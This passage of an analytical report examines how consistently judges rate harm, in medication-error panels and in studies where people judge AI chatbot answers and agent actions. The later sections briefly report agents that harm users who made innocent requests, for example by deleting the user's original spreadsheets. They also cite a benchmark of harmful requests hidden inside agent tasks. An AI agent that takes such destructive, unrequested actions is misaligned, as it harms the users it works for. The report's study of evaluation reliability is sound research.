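Even replacing one physician with a nurse in a panel of four would raise every mean by about 0.3 points. The Dublin trial in *The impact of collaborative pharmaceutical care on hospital discharge medication error prevalence* counted errors that its four judges, all pharmacists or doctors, gave a mean score of 5 or more. If a nurse had replaced one of the doctors, errors that scored 4.7 or above might have counted. In a trial, this would affect both groups of patients. But if a hospital tracks its severe errors from year to year and changes the mix of judges, it could easily mistake the resulting change in numbers for better or worse care.

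Dean and Barber's finding is also limited to 30 judges and one set of 50 medication errors, which the professions ranked similarly enough for the difference not to matter. Bourne and colleagues' optimisation cases show that the difference between professions can depend on the kind of case. A hospital that scores near misses, monitoring failures and wrong doses together therefore can't assume that the difference is the same for all of them.

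There is also little information about how much a judge's harshness depends on profession rather than individual habits. In *Video-based peer assessment of collaborative teamwork in a large-scale interprofessional learning activity*, 1,218 students from eight health professions rated videos of teams at work. Differences in harshness between individual students accounted for 43% of the variance, and differences between professions for 10%. Students rating teamwork are a poor substitute for clinicians scoring medication errors, but if the pattern is similar, a panel with one judge from each profession could still be harsh or lenient because of the individuals on it.

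### A mixed panel or the most consistent profession

Bourne and colleagues conclude that the differences between professions make multidisciplinary views important. Walsh and colleagues emphasise efficiency, and their results imply that a hospital would need a third fewer judges if it used pharmacists instead of physicians. Which policy is better depends on how much pharmacists agree with each other about particular cases that other clinicians would score differently, because a study of pharmacists alone counts that agreement as reliability.

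The table below compares the two policies for ranking errors. The figures for the consistency of individual judges come from the two studies. They rest on the assumptions that the nurses in Walsh and colleagues' study are as consistent as the physicians, and that the ICCs published by Bourne and colleagues are for the mean of ten judges. The size of the shared view, given as a percentage of the variance between cases, is invented and is the same for every profession.

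| Source for the judges' consistency | Judges | Shared view | Pharmacists only | Equal numbers from three professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh and colleagues | 3 | None | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Walsh and colleagues | 3 | 20% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Bourne and colleagues, errors | 6 | None | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Bourne and colleagues, errors | 6 | 20% | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Among Walsh and colleagues' judges, the pharmacists' advantage is small, and a view shared by the pharmacists would cancel it if it accounted for variance equal to about 7% of the case variance. Among the critical care judges, that figure would have to be about 25%, because the nurses in that study were much less consistent. Dean and Barber's result suggests that the true figure for ordinary medication errors is low, so an all-pharmacist panel is a reasonable choice when a hospital only needs a ranking. Such a panel achieves the same reliability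 with fewer people, and pharmacists are often the people who found the errors and know the drugs best.

When a cut-off score defines serious errors, a mixed panel is safer because its average does not depend on how harshly one profession scores, and other hospitals are more likely to accept its count. The average can still be wrong, because combining physicians' and nurses' scores does not show which profession is right. Physicians may score low because they know how often patients recover from an error, or because they underestimate what happens after they leave the bedside. A better test would be to have each profession score a large set of errors with known outcomes and compare the scores with those outcomes, although published cases of this kind tend to be unusually dramatic.

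Panels that mix professions can still produce reproducible severity ratings. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, two teams, each with senior pharmacists and senior physicians, assessed the same patients. Kappa between the teams was 0.85 for the severity of adverse drug events, but only 0.24 for whether such an event had occurred. The teams rated severity with a published classification that describes five grades of harm for various types of event. Explicit descriptions like these probably reduce the influence of professional habits, though they are easier to write for injuries that have happened than for potential harm.

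Whichever policy a hospital chooses, it needs to keep the number of judges from each profession the same for every case. Otherwise, the difference between professions will affect the ranking as well as the count. A hospital that can't guarantee the same mix could adjust the scores using shared reference cases, as long as those cases involve the same kind of error it wants to compare.

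## Votes, discussion and training as alternatives to averaging

A panel that needs a number can average its judges' scores. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an error harmed the patient, the judges can vote instead. They can also talk until they agree, and hospitals can train judges beforehand to score similarly.

### Thirty physicians and a yes-or-no question

In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) gave 30 American and Canadian physicians the same 319 case reports on patients whose health had worsened after they left a hospital in Ontario. The physicians rated on a six-point scale whether medical care had caused the poor outcome, which would make it an adverse event. A score of 4 or more counted as a yes.

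The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26. One physician said yes to 7% of the cases and another to 68%. All 30 said no to seven cases, and the most yes votes any case got was 28. The physicians' country, years since graduation, experience of reviewing records and involvement in lawsuits did not predict how they scored, although with only 30 physicians the study could have missed small or moderate effects.

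### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

Nobody knew which outcomes were adverse events, so the researchers could not mark the judges' answers right or wrong. They used latent class analysis, which estimates judges' accuracy from their pattern of agreement. The analysis assumes that every case belongs to one of two hidden classes, here adverse events and other outcomes, and that each judge has a fixed chance of saying yes to cases in each class. It then finds the class sizes and chances of a yes that make the observed answers most likely.

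Suppose three judges each say yes to 39% of cases. If they answered independently, all three would say yes to about 6% of cases and no to 22%. Suppose instead that all three say yes to 13% and no to 32%. The method attributes the extra unanimity to there being two classes of cases, adverse events and the rest. These figures fit if 48% of cases are adverse events and each judge says yes to 64% of those and 17% of the rest.

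The example uses the values that Forster and colleagues estimated for an average physician. Sensitivity, the share of real adverse events the judge recognises, is 64%. Specificity, the share of other outcomes the judge correctly says are not adverse events, is 83%. When the researchers let accuracy vary between physicians, sensitivity ranged from 6% to 93% and specificity from 50% to 98%.

Because of these differences, one physician's yes can be much stronger evidence of an adverse event than another's, although a simple vote count weights them equally. One strict physician, with a sensitivity of 0.35 and a specificity of 0.98, was about 21 times as likely to say yes to an adverse event as to another outcome. A physician with a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.50 was only 1.4 times as likely to do so.

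"Accuracy" also has a limited meaning here because, as Forster and colleagues write, "agreement defines accuracy". If most of the physicians blamed care for complications that would have happened anyway, the model would treat their view as the truth and estimate a low specificity or sensitivity for any physician who judged the cases correctly.

### How many yes votes are enough

Given these estimates, Bayes' rule turns a vote into a probability. Start with the odds that a case is an adverse event before anyone votes, which depend on the prevalence $p$, the share of all cases that are adverse events. Each yes vote multiplies the odds by 0.64 / 0.17, or 3.76, and each no vote by 0.36 / 0.83, or 0.43:

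$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times 3.76^{\,\text{yes votes}} \times 0.43^{\,\text{no votes}}$$

The estimated prevalence in the study was 47.6%, which makes the starting odds 0.91. (The article also gives 46.4%, which hardly changes the results.) If all three judges vote yes, the odds rise to about 48, a probability of 98%. If there are only two judges and both vote yes, the probability is 93%. Forster and colleagues write that two judges can provide at most 75% certainty, but 75% was just the highest of their chosen thresholds that two judges could pass.

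If only 5% of cases are adverse events, the starting odds are 0.053. Three yes votes out of three then give only a 74% probability that the case is an adverse event, and two out of two give 43%. Five judges would all have to vote yes for the probability to exceed 95%.

The next table shows what three average judges would do with 1,000 cases. All the numbers are derived from the estimates above.

| Rule for calling a case an adverse event | 476 real events: found | False alarms | 50 real events: found | False alarms |
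|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one yes | 454 | 224 | 48 | 407 |
| At least two | 335 | 40 | 35 | 73 |
| All three | 125 | 3 | 13 | 5 |

Requiring a unanimous vote keeps false alarms low but misses about three quarters of the real events. Requiring a majority finds most of them, but when events are rare, two thirds of the cases it flags are false alarms. A hospital might therefore accept one or two votes when choosing which cases to investigate, but it needs a stricter rule when publishing a count of adverse events.

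A panel voting on whether medication errors could have killed someone can't take its voting rule from a study in which nearly half the cases were positive, because few errors are that dangerous. The same problem would arise with votes on AI agents' blocked actions if most of those actions were harmless.

A majority is also an arbitrary cutoff. At the study's prevalence, a case with 14 yes votes out of 30 has a more than 99% probability of being an adverse event, because an average adverse event would get 19 yes votes and an average other outcome only five. Majority voting classified 35% of the cases as adverse events, well below the model's estimate of nearly half.

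### When judges make the same mistakes

The calculation multiplies the odds once for every vote. This is correct only if the judges err independently, meaning that once the truth about a case is known, one judge's answer doesn't help predict another's. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) explain why medical tests often lack this independence. Severe disease is easier for every test to detect, and tests that work in similar ways make similar mistakes. Much the same applies to physicians who read the same case report.

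The 30 physicians' answers suggest that their errors were not independent. With a specificity of 0.83, 30 independent judges would all say no to a given non-event about 0.4% of the time. That implies fewer than one such case in the study, but there were seven, so some cases must have been easier than others.

Keddie and colleagues simulated five tests on 500 people and found that assuming independent errors biased the accuracy estimates when the errors were related. The genetics paper *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* states that a general positive correlation makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that the prevalence estimate can also be wrong. The physicians may therefore have been less accurate than the estimates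 of 0.64 and 0.83.

Shared mistakes also make the vote less reliable. In an invented example, one in 20 of the cases that are not adverse events has a report so misleading that every judge says yes, while each judge's overall specificity stays at 0.83. If all three judges say yes, the probability that the case is an adverse event is then 82% at the study's prevalence, compared with 98% if the judges' mistakes were independent. When events are rare, it is 21% instead of 74%.

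Adding judges makes a unanimous yes even less convincing in this example. When events are rare and five judges all vote yes, the probability that the event is real falls to 10%. Each judge misses a third of real events, so all five seldom vote yes on one, but they always vote yes on the misleading cases. Because the case report is what misleads them, improving it would help more than adding a sixth judge.

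### Voting on a category of harm

Panels can also decide an error's severity by vote. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, the researchers accepted an NCC MERP category if at least two of the three neonatologists chose it. If all three chose different categories, the researchers excluded the error from the analysis and discussed it separately. Excluding the errors that judges find hardest to classify makes a hospital's errors look more clear-cut than they are.

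A majority vote also doesn't reflect how far the third judge's rating is from the other two. If two judges choose C (no harm) and one chooses G (permanent harm), the result is C, just as if the third judge had chosen D. An average would reflect the difference. Ignoring the size of the disagreement protects the panel's result if the third judge misread the case, but it also hides a warning if that judge noticed something the others missed.

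Votes use less of the judges' information than scores do. For example, the invented judges in the explanation of generalizability theory give individual scores with a standard error of two points. If a case deserves a 6 and the cut-off is 5, the mean of three judges' scores would fall on the correct side 81% of the time, while a majority vote by the same judges would be correct 77% of the time. A majority vote by five judges would be correct 83% of the time, slightly less often than the mean of four judges' scores.

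Some panels set a threshold for consensus. Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen (2026), in *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors and Developing Safeguards*, had seven Finnish experts grade 47 potassium errors from intensive care in an online survey. Consensus required at least 70% of the experts, in practice five of the seven, to choose the same broad level of harm. A narrow spread of grades on the full eight-point scale could also count as consensus.

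The experts reached consensus on 42 of the 47 errors. By a count from the published results, five of those 42 qualified only because the ratings had a narrow spread, as just four experts chose the same level. The panel agreed with the original classification, usually made by a head nurse, on only 25 of the 47 errors (kappa 0.34). It rated 13 errors as more severe and six as less severe. The original classifiers had recorded the harm from the other three as unknown.

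Consensus among seven experts therefore did not reliably predict whether the ward's own classifiers would agree. Because the experts and the head nurses had different jobs, this result does not show how often a second expert panel would have disagreed. Measuring that would require separate panels to judge the same cases.

### What discussion does to agreement

Many panels discuss each case before deciding. The Harm Associated with Medication Error Classification (HAMEC) is a scale for both potential and actual harm. Its developers recommend at least three judges from several professions and a chair who leads them to a majority decision.

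Discussion can raise agreement considerably. Okoniewska, Santana and colleagues (2016), in *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, interviewed 1,347 patients a month after they left a Canadian hospital. Two of the team's three physicians read each of 369 reports of new or worsening problems and judged whether medical care was the cause. Kappa for the three pairs of physicians ranged from 0.14 to 0.33. After the physicians met to discuss their disagreements and rated the cases again, kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.76. A third physician decided the 30 cases on which the pair still disagreed.

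Some agreement was built into the rules for the study's six-point scale, because a physician who chose 4 could never cause a disagreement. If the other physician chose 5 or 6, the case counted as an adverse event, and if the other chose 3 or lower, it did not.

We would expect kappa to rise when two people meet in order to agree, even if their decisions have not become more reliable. To find out whether they have, researchers have to compare those decisions with the decisions of people who did not attend the meeting.

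In an experiment that allowed this comparison, thirteen physicians reviewed the hospital records of 95 patients with serious problems such as kidney failure or abnormal potassium levels. They first judged independently how far medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been. Then they discussed each record in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and scored it again.

The table's first two columns of figures are the measured reliabilities. The last column, calculated from them, estimates how closely one pair's mean score would match another's.

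| Question and stage | Two physicians in the same pair | Two physicians in different pairs | Means of two different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, before discussion | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Cause, after discussion | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Quality of care, before | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Quality of care, after | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Discussion made partners agree much more with each other but hardly any more with everyone else. The last column treats the reliabilities as correlations and divides the figure for different pairs by $(1 + r)/2$, where $r$ is the figure for the same pair. The result hardly changed after discussion, so a hospital that averaged each pair's scores would have gained nothing from the discussions. On the question of cause, the mean score of two physicians who had never worked together would have been slightly more reliable, at 0.53.

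When judges persuade each other, they end up sharing the same error, so averaging their scores removes less error. The score they settle on may depend on who speaks first or most confidently, which will differ between panels.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, filmed four panels, with 42 scientists in total, scoring grant applications from 1 (best) to 9. The panels worked from the same pool of 25 cancer research applications. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After discussion, it rose from 0.09 to 0.67 within panels but fell from 0.23 to −0.05 between panels.

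One application started with an average score of 3.0 in two of the panels. In the first, the three scientists who had studied it most closely each announced a final score of 4. The chair said 4 was a very good score given the concerns they had raised, and all three changed to 5. In the second panel, it finished with a score of 3.

The researchers found 71 moments when panel members explained or challenged a score in this way. Through such exchanges, each panel can develop its own idea of what a 4 means. A severity panel could do the same with its 0-to-10 scale, and its members would then agree closely on scores that another panel would not reproduce.

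The fall in agreement between panels is less certain than the rise within them, because only 12 applications were discussed in more than one panel. Grant applications also differ from medication errors, for which judges can look up the pharmacology. But Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 65 applications and two panels in which discussion did not improve reliability either, and the experiment with hospital records supports the same conclusion.

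Discussion is still useful for correcting factual mistakes, such as when one judge has overlooked a blood test. A panel can keep this benefit by letting judges ask questions about the case without revealing their scores, as in the Malaysian study of newborns. If a panel does discuss scores, it should keep the original ones and calculate reliability from those, because agreement after the meeting mostly reflects how far the discussion brought the scores together.

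### A full panel procedure for actual harm

*Developing a process to measure actual harm from medication error* (2024) describes a procedure that combines independent reading with discussion. It covers 26,369 medication orders and 5,137 observed doses at a children's hospital. The orders match those in the Australian trial of electronic prescribing reported in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, which describes how the trial's panels worked.

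Each error first received a score for potential harm from 1 to 5. Only patients with an error scored 3 or higher moved to the next stage. Clinically trained researchers removed errors that had never reached the patient and wrote a case report with the child's history, test results and treatment before and after the error. A paediatrician, a paediatric nurse and a pharmacist or clinical pharmacologist each read the report alone. They then met to agree on whether the child had suffered harm, how severe it was on the HAMEC scale and how likely the error was to have caused it.

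The 28 panels reviewed 566 case reports and found harm in 89, including eight cases of serious harm. This took far more effort than scoring short descriptions from 0 to 10. The panels for prescribing errors alone ran from 2019 to 2021, although the pandemic caused some of the delay.

The panels had to rely on what hospital staff had written down. For more than 80% of the prescribing errors, staff had shown no sign of noticing the mistake, so they rarely ordered the tests that might have revealed harm. The panels generally treated a lack of evidence as a lack of harm. To show this uncertainty, they also rated their confidence when they found no harm, and they were very confident in 65% of those cases. In the remaining third, a finding of "no harm" is closer to a finding that nobody recorded any.

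The first step also limits what the panels could find. About 73% of the prescribing errors had a potential harm score of 1 or 2, and any harm from those would go uncounted unless the same patient also had a higher-scoring error. A hospital copying the procedure could send the panels a random sample of low-scoring errors to check for missed harm. It could also send some cases to two panels to see whether both found harm in the same children.

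### Better judgement or a shared convention

Three pharmacists, each working alone, scored potential harm in the trial. After they had practised together with a written guide, their lowest kappa for severity, measured against the most experienced pharmacist's answers, was 0.76, and a year later it was 1.0.

Better judgement alone does not easily explain perfect agreement about harm that never happened. The guide could not have covered what every error would have done to every child. The pharmacists more likely learned to classify errors according to the guide and the views of their most experienced colleague. If that colleague underestimated the danger of a particular antibiotic, the other two would have had to underestimate it too for the group to reach a kappa of 1.0.

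A shared convention still helped keep the trial's comparison of paper charts with electronic prescribing fair, and it allowed one pharmacist to score each error instead of three or four.

The pharmacists gave 1,464 errors a score of 3 or more, which counted as potentially harmful, and 2,460 a score of 2. If their convention had placed a quarter of those 2,460 errors one level higher, the total number of potentially harmful errors would have risen by 42%, but kappa could still have been 1.0.

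Instruction alone does not seem to produce this kind of agreement. The 30 physicians in the study by Forster and colleagues also had standardised training, and their median kappa was 0.26. The nine clinicians in *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events* reached 0.51 after a standardised session. Neither study describes raters practising on shared cases and comparing their answers, as the pharmacists did. But the pharmacists also had a different task, so practice may not explain all of the difference in agreement.

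Working together can also bring judges into closer agreement without formal training. In the experiment with 13 physicians, partners agreed more closely than physicians from different pairs, even in the scores they gave before discussing each record, probably because they had picked up each other's habits from earlier cases.

Instead of training judges, a panel could select better ones. Forster and colleagues suggest first testing physicians on practice cases. If other physicians' votes determine the correct answers, this selects people who agree with the majority, so cases with known outcomes would be a better test. Choosing judges by their credentials is less promising. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian research funders and found that most of the factors they examined, which included reviewers' experience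 and expertise, had only small effects on agreement.

Researchers could test whether trained pharmacists agree because they share the same judgement or because they learned the same conventions in training. They could train two groups with the same written guide but different instructors, then have both score the same new errors. If agreement between the groups were as high as agreement within them, other hospitals could expect similar scores from the guide. If it were lower, much of the agreement within each group would have come from the training discussions, and a hospital that adopted only the guide would not get the same level of agreement.

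## How well people agree when they judge AI systems

Agreement among people who judge AI systems varies about as much as agreement among clinicians who judge medication errors. In studies from 2025 and 2026, chance-corrected agreement ranges from slightly below zero to 0.82. The judging tasks also differed widely, and only some involved rating how bad the harm was.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

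In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 language model answers to invented messages about mental health problems, from ADHD to suicidal thoughts. Each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. One was how severe the harm could be if the user acted on the answer, where 1 meant that death or irreversible harm was likely and 5 meant no foreseeable harm. Because the messages were invented, these scores measured potential harm, as with a prescription error caught before it reaches the patient.

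When psychiatrists rated severity, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.186 for one judge and 0.406 for the mean of three. Single clinicians using the 0-to-10 scale for medication errors reach roughly 0.50 to 0.67. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a panel of these psychiatrists would need 18 judges to reach 0.8 (4 × 0.814 / 0.186 = 17.5, rounded up). The 95% interval for the single-judge ICC is 0.102 to 0.272, which corresponds to a panel of 11 to 36 judges.

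The psychiatrists had spent 90 minutes going through the scales, scoring practice answers and discussing their differences, so lack of preparation is not an obvious explanation.

The answers were probably too alike, though. The three psychiatrists' average severity scores were 3.94, 4.32 and 4.73, so most answers were near the safe end of the scale. On average, the scores for an answer differed from their mean by about 0.48 points. With three judges giving whole numbers, that implies a variance of at least 0.41 between scores for the same answer, or a standard deviation of about 0.64 points. If this error variance had stayed at 0.41 but the answers had ranged more widely, with a variance of 1, single-judge reliability would have been 0.71 and two judges would have been enough. The error would probably grow too, because judges have more room to disagree in the middle of a scale. Still, ranking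 a set of mostly safe answers takes 18 judges, and spotting a clearly dangerous one should take fewer.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where mistakes would matter most. Across all eight qualities, their scores differed from the mean by an average of 0.60 points for these answers and 0.46 for answers about ADHD.

### Was the disagreement systematic?

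Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was systematic rather than random, and that neither averaging scores nor adding judges can resolve it. The evidence is strong for one quality, which they call boundaries and define as how clearly an answer explains the AI's limits and points the user to professional help. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

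The gap between Rater A's and Rater C's scores was too regular for carelessness to explain. In an interview afterwards, Rater C reported giving a high score only if the answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeing a professional.

The evidence that raters differ in a consistent direction is weaker for severity of harm. The paper's main evidence is that Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, but those figures pool all eight qualities. On severity alone, Rater C averaged higher than Rater A (4.73 versus 4.32). A 5 in the printed rubric means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C was the most lenient of the three on harm, despite being the strictest on most other qualities. The paper instead interprets Rater C's high scores as a sign that this psychiatrist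 saw more harm, which would fit a generally strict outlook.

The published averages also show that some judges consistently scoring higher than others could explain less than two fifths of the disagreement on severity. The variance between the three psychiatrists' averages is 0.156, while the variance between scores for the same answer is at least 0.41. Subtracting each psychiatrist's average before comparing scores would have raised single-judge reliability from 0.186 to at most 0.27, and a panel would still need about 11 judges.

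The rest of the disagreement could come from psychiatrists' stable views about particular answers or from inconsistent scoring. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so the data can't separate the two. The interviews make stable views plausible, but people can explain their principles coherently and still apply them inconsistently.

A steady gap between judges can make Krippendorff's alpha negative even when they rank the answers identically. If one judge scores four answers 4, 4, 5 and 5 and another scores them 2, 2, 3 and 3, alpha for numerical scores is −0.40. The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries therefore doesn't establish the paper's interpretation that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, at 0.087, so the psychiatrists' scores tended, if anything, to rise and fall together.

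### What an average means when principles differ

The paper understates the effect of averaging. If two separate panels of 18 psychiatrists from the same population scored the answers, their mean scores would produce similar rankings even if every judge held firm principles. The mean would be a reproducible estimate of what psychiatrists think on average.

A panel's mean score might not reflect a standard that any of its judges holds. Suppose some judges give an answer a 4 for boundaries because it suggests professional help, and the others give it a 2 because it never states that it comes from an AI. The mean is 3.3 if a third of the panel belongs to the stricter group and 2.7 if two thirds do. With a cut-off of 3, the answer passes or fails depending on who is on the panel. The organizers would do better to decide whether answers must include that statement and then ask the judges to check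 for it.

Judges also disagree about severity partly because they have to picture the user, and, as Rater B put it, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The same answer may be harmless to one user and dangerous to another, so averaging over several imagined users gives a reasonable estimate of the harm across real ones. A hospital can average clinicians' ideas of a typical patient for the same reason.

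Judges can also disagree about the level of harm and still rank broad kinds of harm the same way. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, four annotators rated the test's prompts. Alpha was 0.632 for harmfulness and between 0.43 and 0.56 for the measures of severity. The annotators' median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but their rankings of the categories of harm were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. However, the correlation is only weak evidence of agreement on single prompts, because it compares averages over many of them.

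### When to interrupt an agent

Agreement was lowest in a study that didn't ask about harm. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three annotators read the record of an AI agent fixing a bug in astronomy software. For each of its 56 actions, they marked whether someone should have made the agent pause, reconsider its approach or explain what it was unsure about.

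The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. Only six actions got flags from two annotators, and none got flags from all three. When the type of intervention was ignored, kappa for the three pairs of annotators was 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18, and alpha for all three annotators was 0.05.

Raw agreement looks much better. Based on the published counts, the pairs agreed on 86%, 70% and 63% of actions, mainly because they left most actions unflagged. Rare flags make a high kappa harder to reach, but they don't explain these results, because the three kappas could still have been as high as 0.84, 0.63 and 0.49 given how many actions each annotator flagged. The pair with the lowest kappa shared no flags, although between one and two would be expected by chance.

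The task makes agreement difficult. Interrupting an agent that keeps repeating a failing fix may be justified at any of ten consecutive steps, but two annotators who choose neighbouring steps count as disagreeing. The instructions were also easy to misread. One annotator at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification and had to start again with a clearer brief. Judges of a blocked action would not have to choose a step, because the block already identifies it. One record with three annotators is very little evidence about how people judge agents in general.

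### Yes-or-no labels for agents' actions

The highest agreement was a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.82. It comes from OASIS, a set of 435 tasks that tests whether agents notice harmful requests hidden in longer jobs. For *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recruited six specialists in fields such as AI safety and cybersecurity. At least three of them reviewed each task and decided whether the action at each step was harmful.

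Several features of the design raised that figure. A language model wrote the tasks, so the harm in them was deliberate. The written criteria settled many hard cases in advance. For example, looking up someone's public profile counted as harmless even if a later step used the profile for a scam. Only specialists who had reached a set level of agreement in training could take part.

The specialists also saw a suggested label for each step, which they confirmed or corrected. This can raise agreement a lot without improving anyone's judgement. As an invented example, suppose two judges working unaided would agree on 75% of steps, and half the steps are harmful, which gives a kappa of 0.50. If both accept the suggested label on the same half of the steps, they agree on 87.5% of all steps and kappa rises to 0.75. Nobody knows how often the specialists accepted a label without much thought.

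A study of agents that operate smartphones avoided this problem. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed two judges the user's instruction, the screen and the agent's next action. The judges could not see the existing labels or each other's answers. They called each action safe, unsafe or useless, where "useless" meant that the action did neither the safe nor the unsafe thing. On 158 representative actions they agreed 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.87). On 40 borderline actions, kappa was 0.75 (0.57 to 0.91).

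The two judges worked in product operations and were not safety specialists, yet they agreed with each other far more than the psychiatrists did. A written protocol defined what the agent could do without asking the user again. If an agent taps "subscribe" on a payment page and the protocol requires confirmation, the judges have little room to disagree. The third label may also explain part of the agreement, because a tap on an irrelevant part of the screen is easy to recognise.

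The protocol settles much of what judges would otherwise have to decide. When the researchers automatically rescored 200 stored actions by Gemini 3.1 Pro under a different protocol, the share labelled unsafe rose from 7.5% to 34.0%. Two judges could reach the same high kappa under either protocol, so high agreement doesn't show that the protocol is right. The same applies to trained pharmacists who share a scoring convention.

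Agreement dropped when judges had to infer what the user wanted. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that harm users who asked for something innocent. In one case, a user asked an agent to merge two spreadsheets and clean up the desktop, and the agent deleted the originals. Three researchers reviewed 166 runs that an automatic evaluator had flagged as harmful. They checked whether the evaluator had read the run correctly, whether the behaviour was harmful, whether the request was innocent, and whether the agent had acted deliberately.

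By majority vote, the researchers confirmed 79.5% of the flagged runs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.453. They were unanimous less often about whether the harm was real and whether the request was innocent than about the other two questions. Kappa was also lower because the researchers judged only flagged runs, few of which were harmless. If each researcher confirmed about 80% of runs and the kappa refers to the final verdict, pairs of researchers agreed on roughly 82% of runs on average. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs, the same rate of agreement would give a kappa of about 0.65.

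### Why the figures differ so much

| Study | Judges | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modgil | 3 | Should someone step in at this action? | Kappa −0.18 to 0.35 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 | How severe is the potential harm, from 1 to 5? | ICC 0.19 |
| Jones, Zhang and colleagues | 3 | Is this flagged run a real case of unintended harm? | Kappa 0.45 |
| *DisaBench* | 4 | How severe is the harm in this prompt? | Alpha 0.43 to 0.56 |
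| Tang and colleagues | 2 | Is this action safe, unsafe or useless? | Kappa 0.75 to 0.78 |
| Ma and colleagues | At least 3 per task | Is this step harmful? | Kappa 0.82 |

The coefficients are not on a common scale, so small differences between rows aren't meaningful. The large differences can't all come from whether judges gave a grade or answered yes or no, because the lowest coefficients are for a yes-or-no question. Written rules about what counts seem to matter more. Both studies with a kappa of 0.75 or higher gave judges rules for what counted and what didn't. The annotators of the bug-fixing agent also had a written rubric, but each had to interpret terms such as "confused" and "searching aimlessly".

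Judges also agree more when cases are clear. A scam that someone wrote into a task is easier to label than a deletion the user may or may not have wanted. No study varied one of these features while holding the others fixed, so how much each contributes is unknown. A direct test would give the same agent actions to two groups of judges, one with a protocol and one without.

### How close these studies come to a blocked action

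Across the studies in the table, the only people who graded severity were the psychiatrists and the disability annotators, and neither group was judging an agent's actions. In the computer-use study, a language model graded the harm that agents caused, from none to critical, and the human judges decided only whether the harm was real.

The nearest match to this report's topic is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a test of medical advice built from real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for help. Each case has a list of steps a doctor might take, such as starting a five-day course of an antibiotic. Twenty-nine physicians rated 4,249 of these steps, with three ratings for each. The scale covered how far a step's benefit outweighed its harm, and how severe the harm would be if a doctor took a wrong step or left out a right one.

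These physicians, like the judges of a blocked action, had to predict the effect of something that had not been done. Their ratings for a step fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time, but that figure isn't corrected for chance. It also covers steps classed as appropriate or inappropriate, so it may leave out the doubtful ones in between. The scale adapts an older one on which scores of 7 to 9 mean "appropriate". If the new version keeps that band, any three physicians who all consider a step appropriate will be within two points of each other, even if they disagree about how much it matters.

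Physicians also have guidelines and long experience of what an antibiotic does. The damage a blocked command to delete a database would have done depends on facts about the particular system, such as whether it had a recent backup and who was using the data. No one in these studies estimated how much harm an agent's blocked action would have done, so the reliability of a single judge on that question has not been measured.

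## How many judges a panel for blocked agent actions needs

No published generalizability study appears to cover AI agents' blocked actions, so any panel size for them is inferred, mostly from medicine. A verdict on one action needs three or four judges if blocked actions are as easy to judge as short descriptions of medication errors, and about twelve if they are as hard to judge as whether better care would have prevented a hospital death.

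The closest studies of AI measured other things. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to AI safety benchmarks and reported a reliability coefficient of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. However, it compared models, and the sources of error were the benchmarks and the software around each model, not human judges. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) calculated that ranking eight AI models reliably would take 27 human judges. Their judges rated how well emojis matched the emotion in a sentence, which has little in common with estimating damage.

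A severity scale for agents also exists, but it doesn't distinguish between blocked actions. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) sorts agents' actions into seven levels, according to whether the action was reversible, whether it reached another party and whether it gave someone new access. Every harmful attempt that a control stopped goes into the second-lowest level, so a blocked attempt to delete one draft gets the same grade as a blocked attempt to publish a customer database. Category B of the NCC MERP index has the same problem, and the remedy from medicine should work here too, with judges told to assume that the action went through.

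### What carries over from medicine

A blocked action, like an intercepted prescription, has no outcome to observe, and the judges work from a written record. Mixed expertise is useful in both cases. A security engineer knows what a stolen password gives access to, an operations engineer knows whether the backups work, and someone from payroll knows what happens if salaries arrive two days late.

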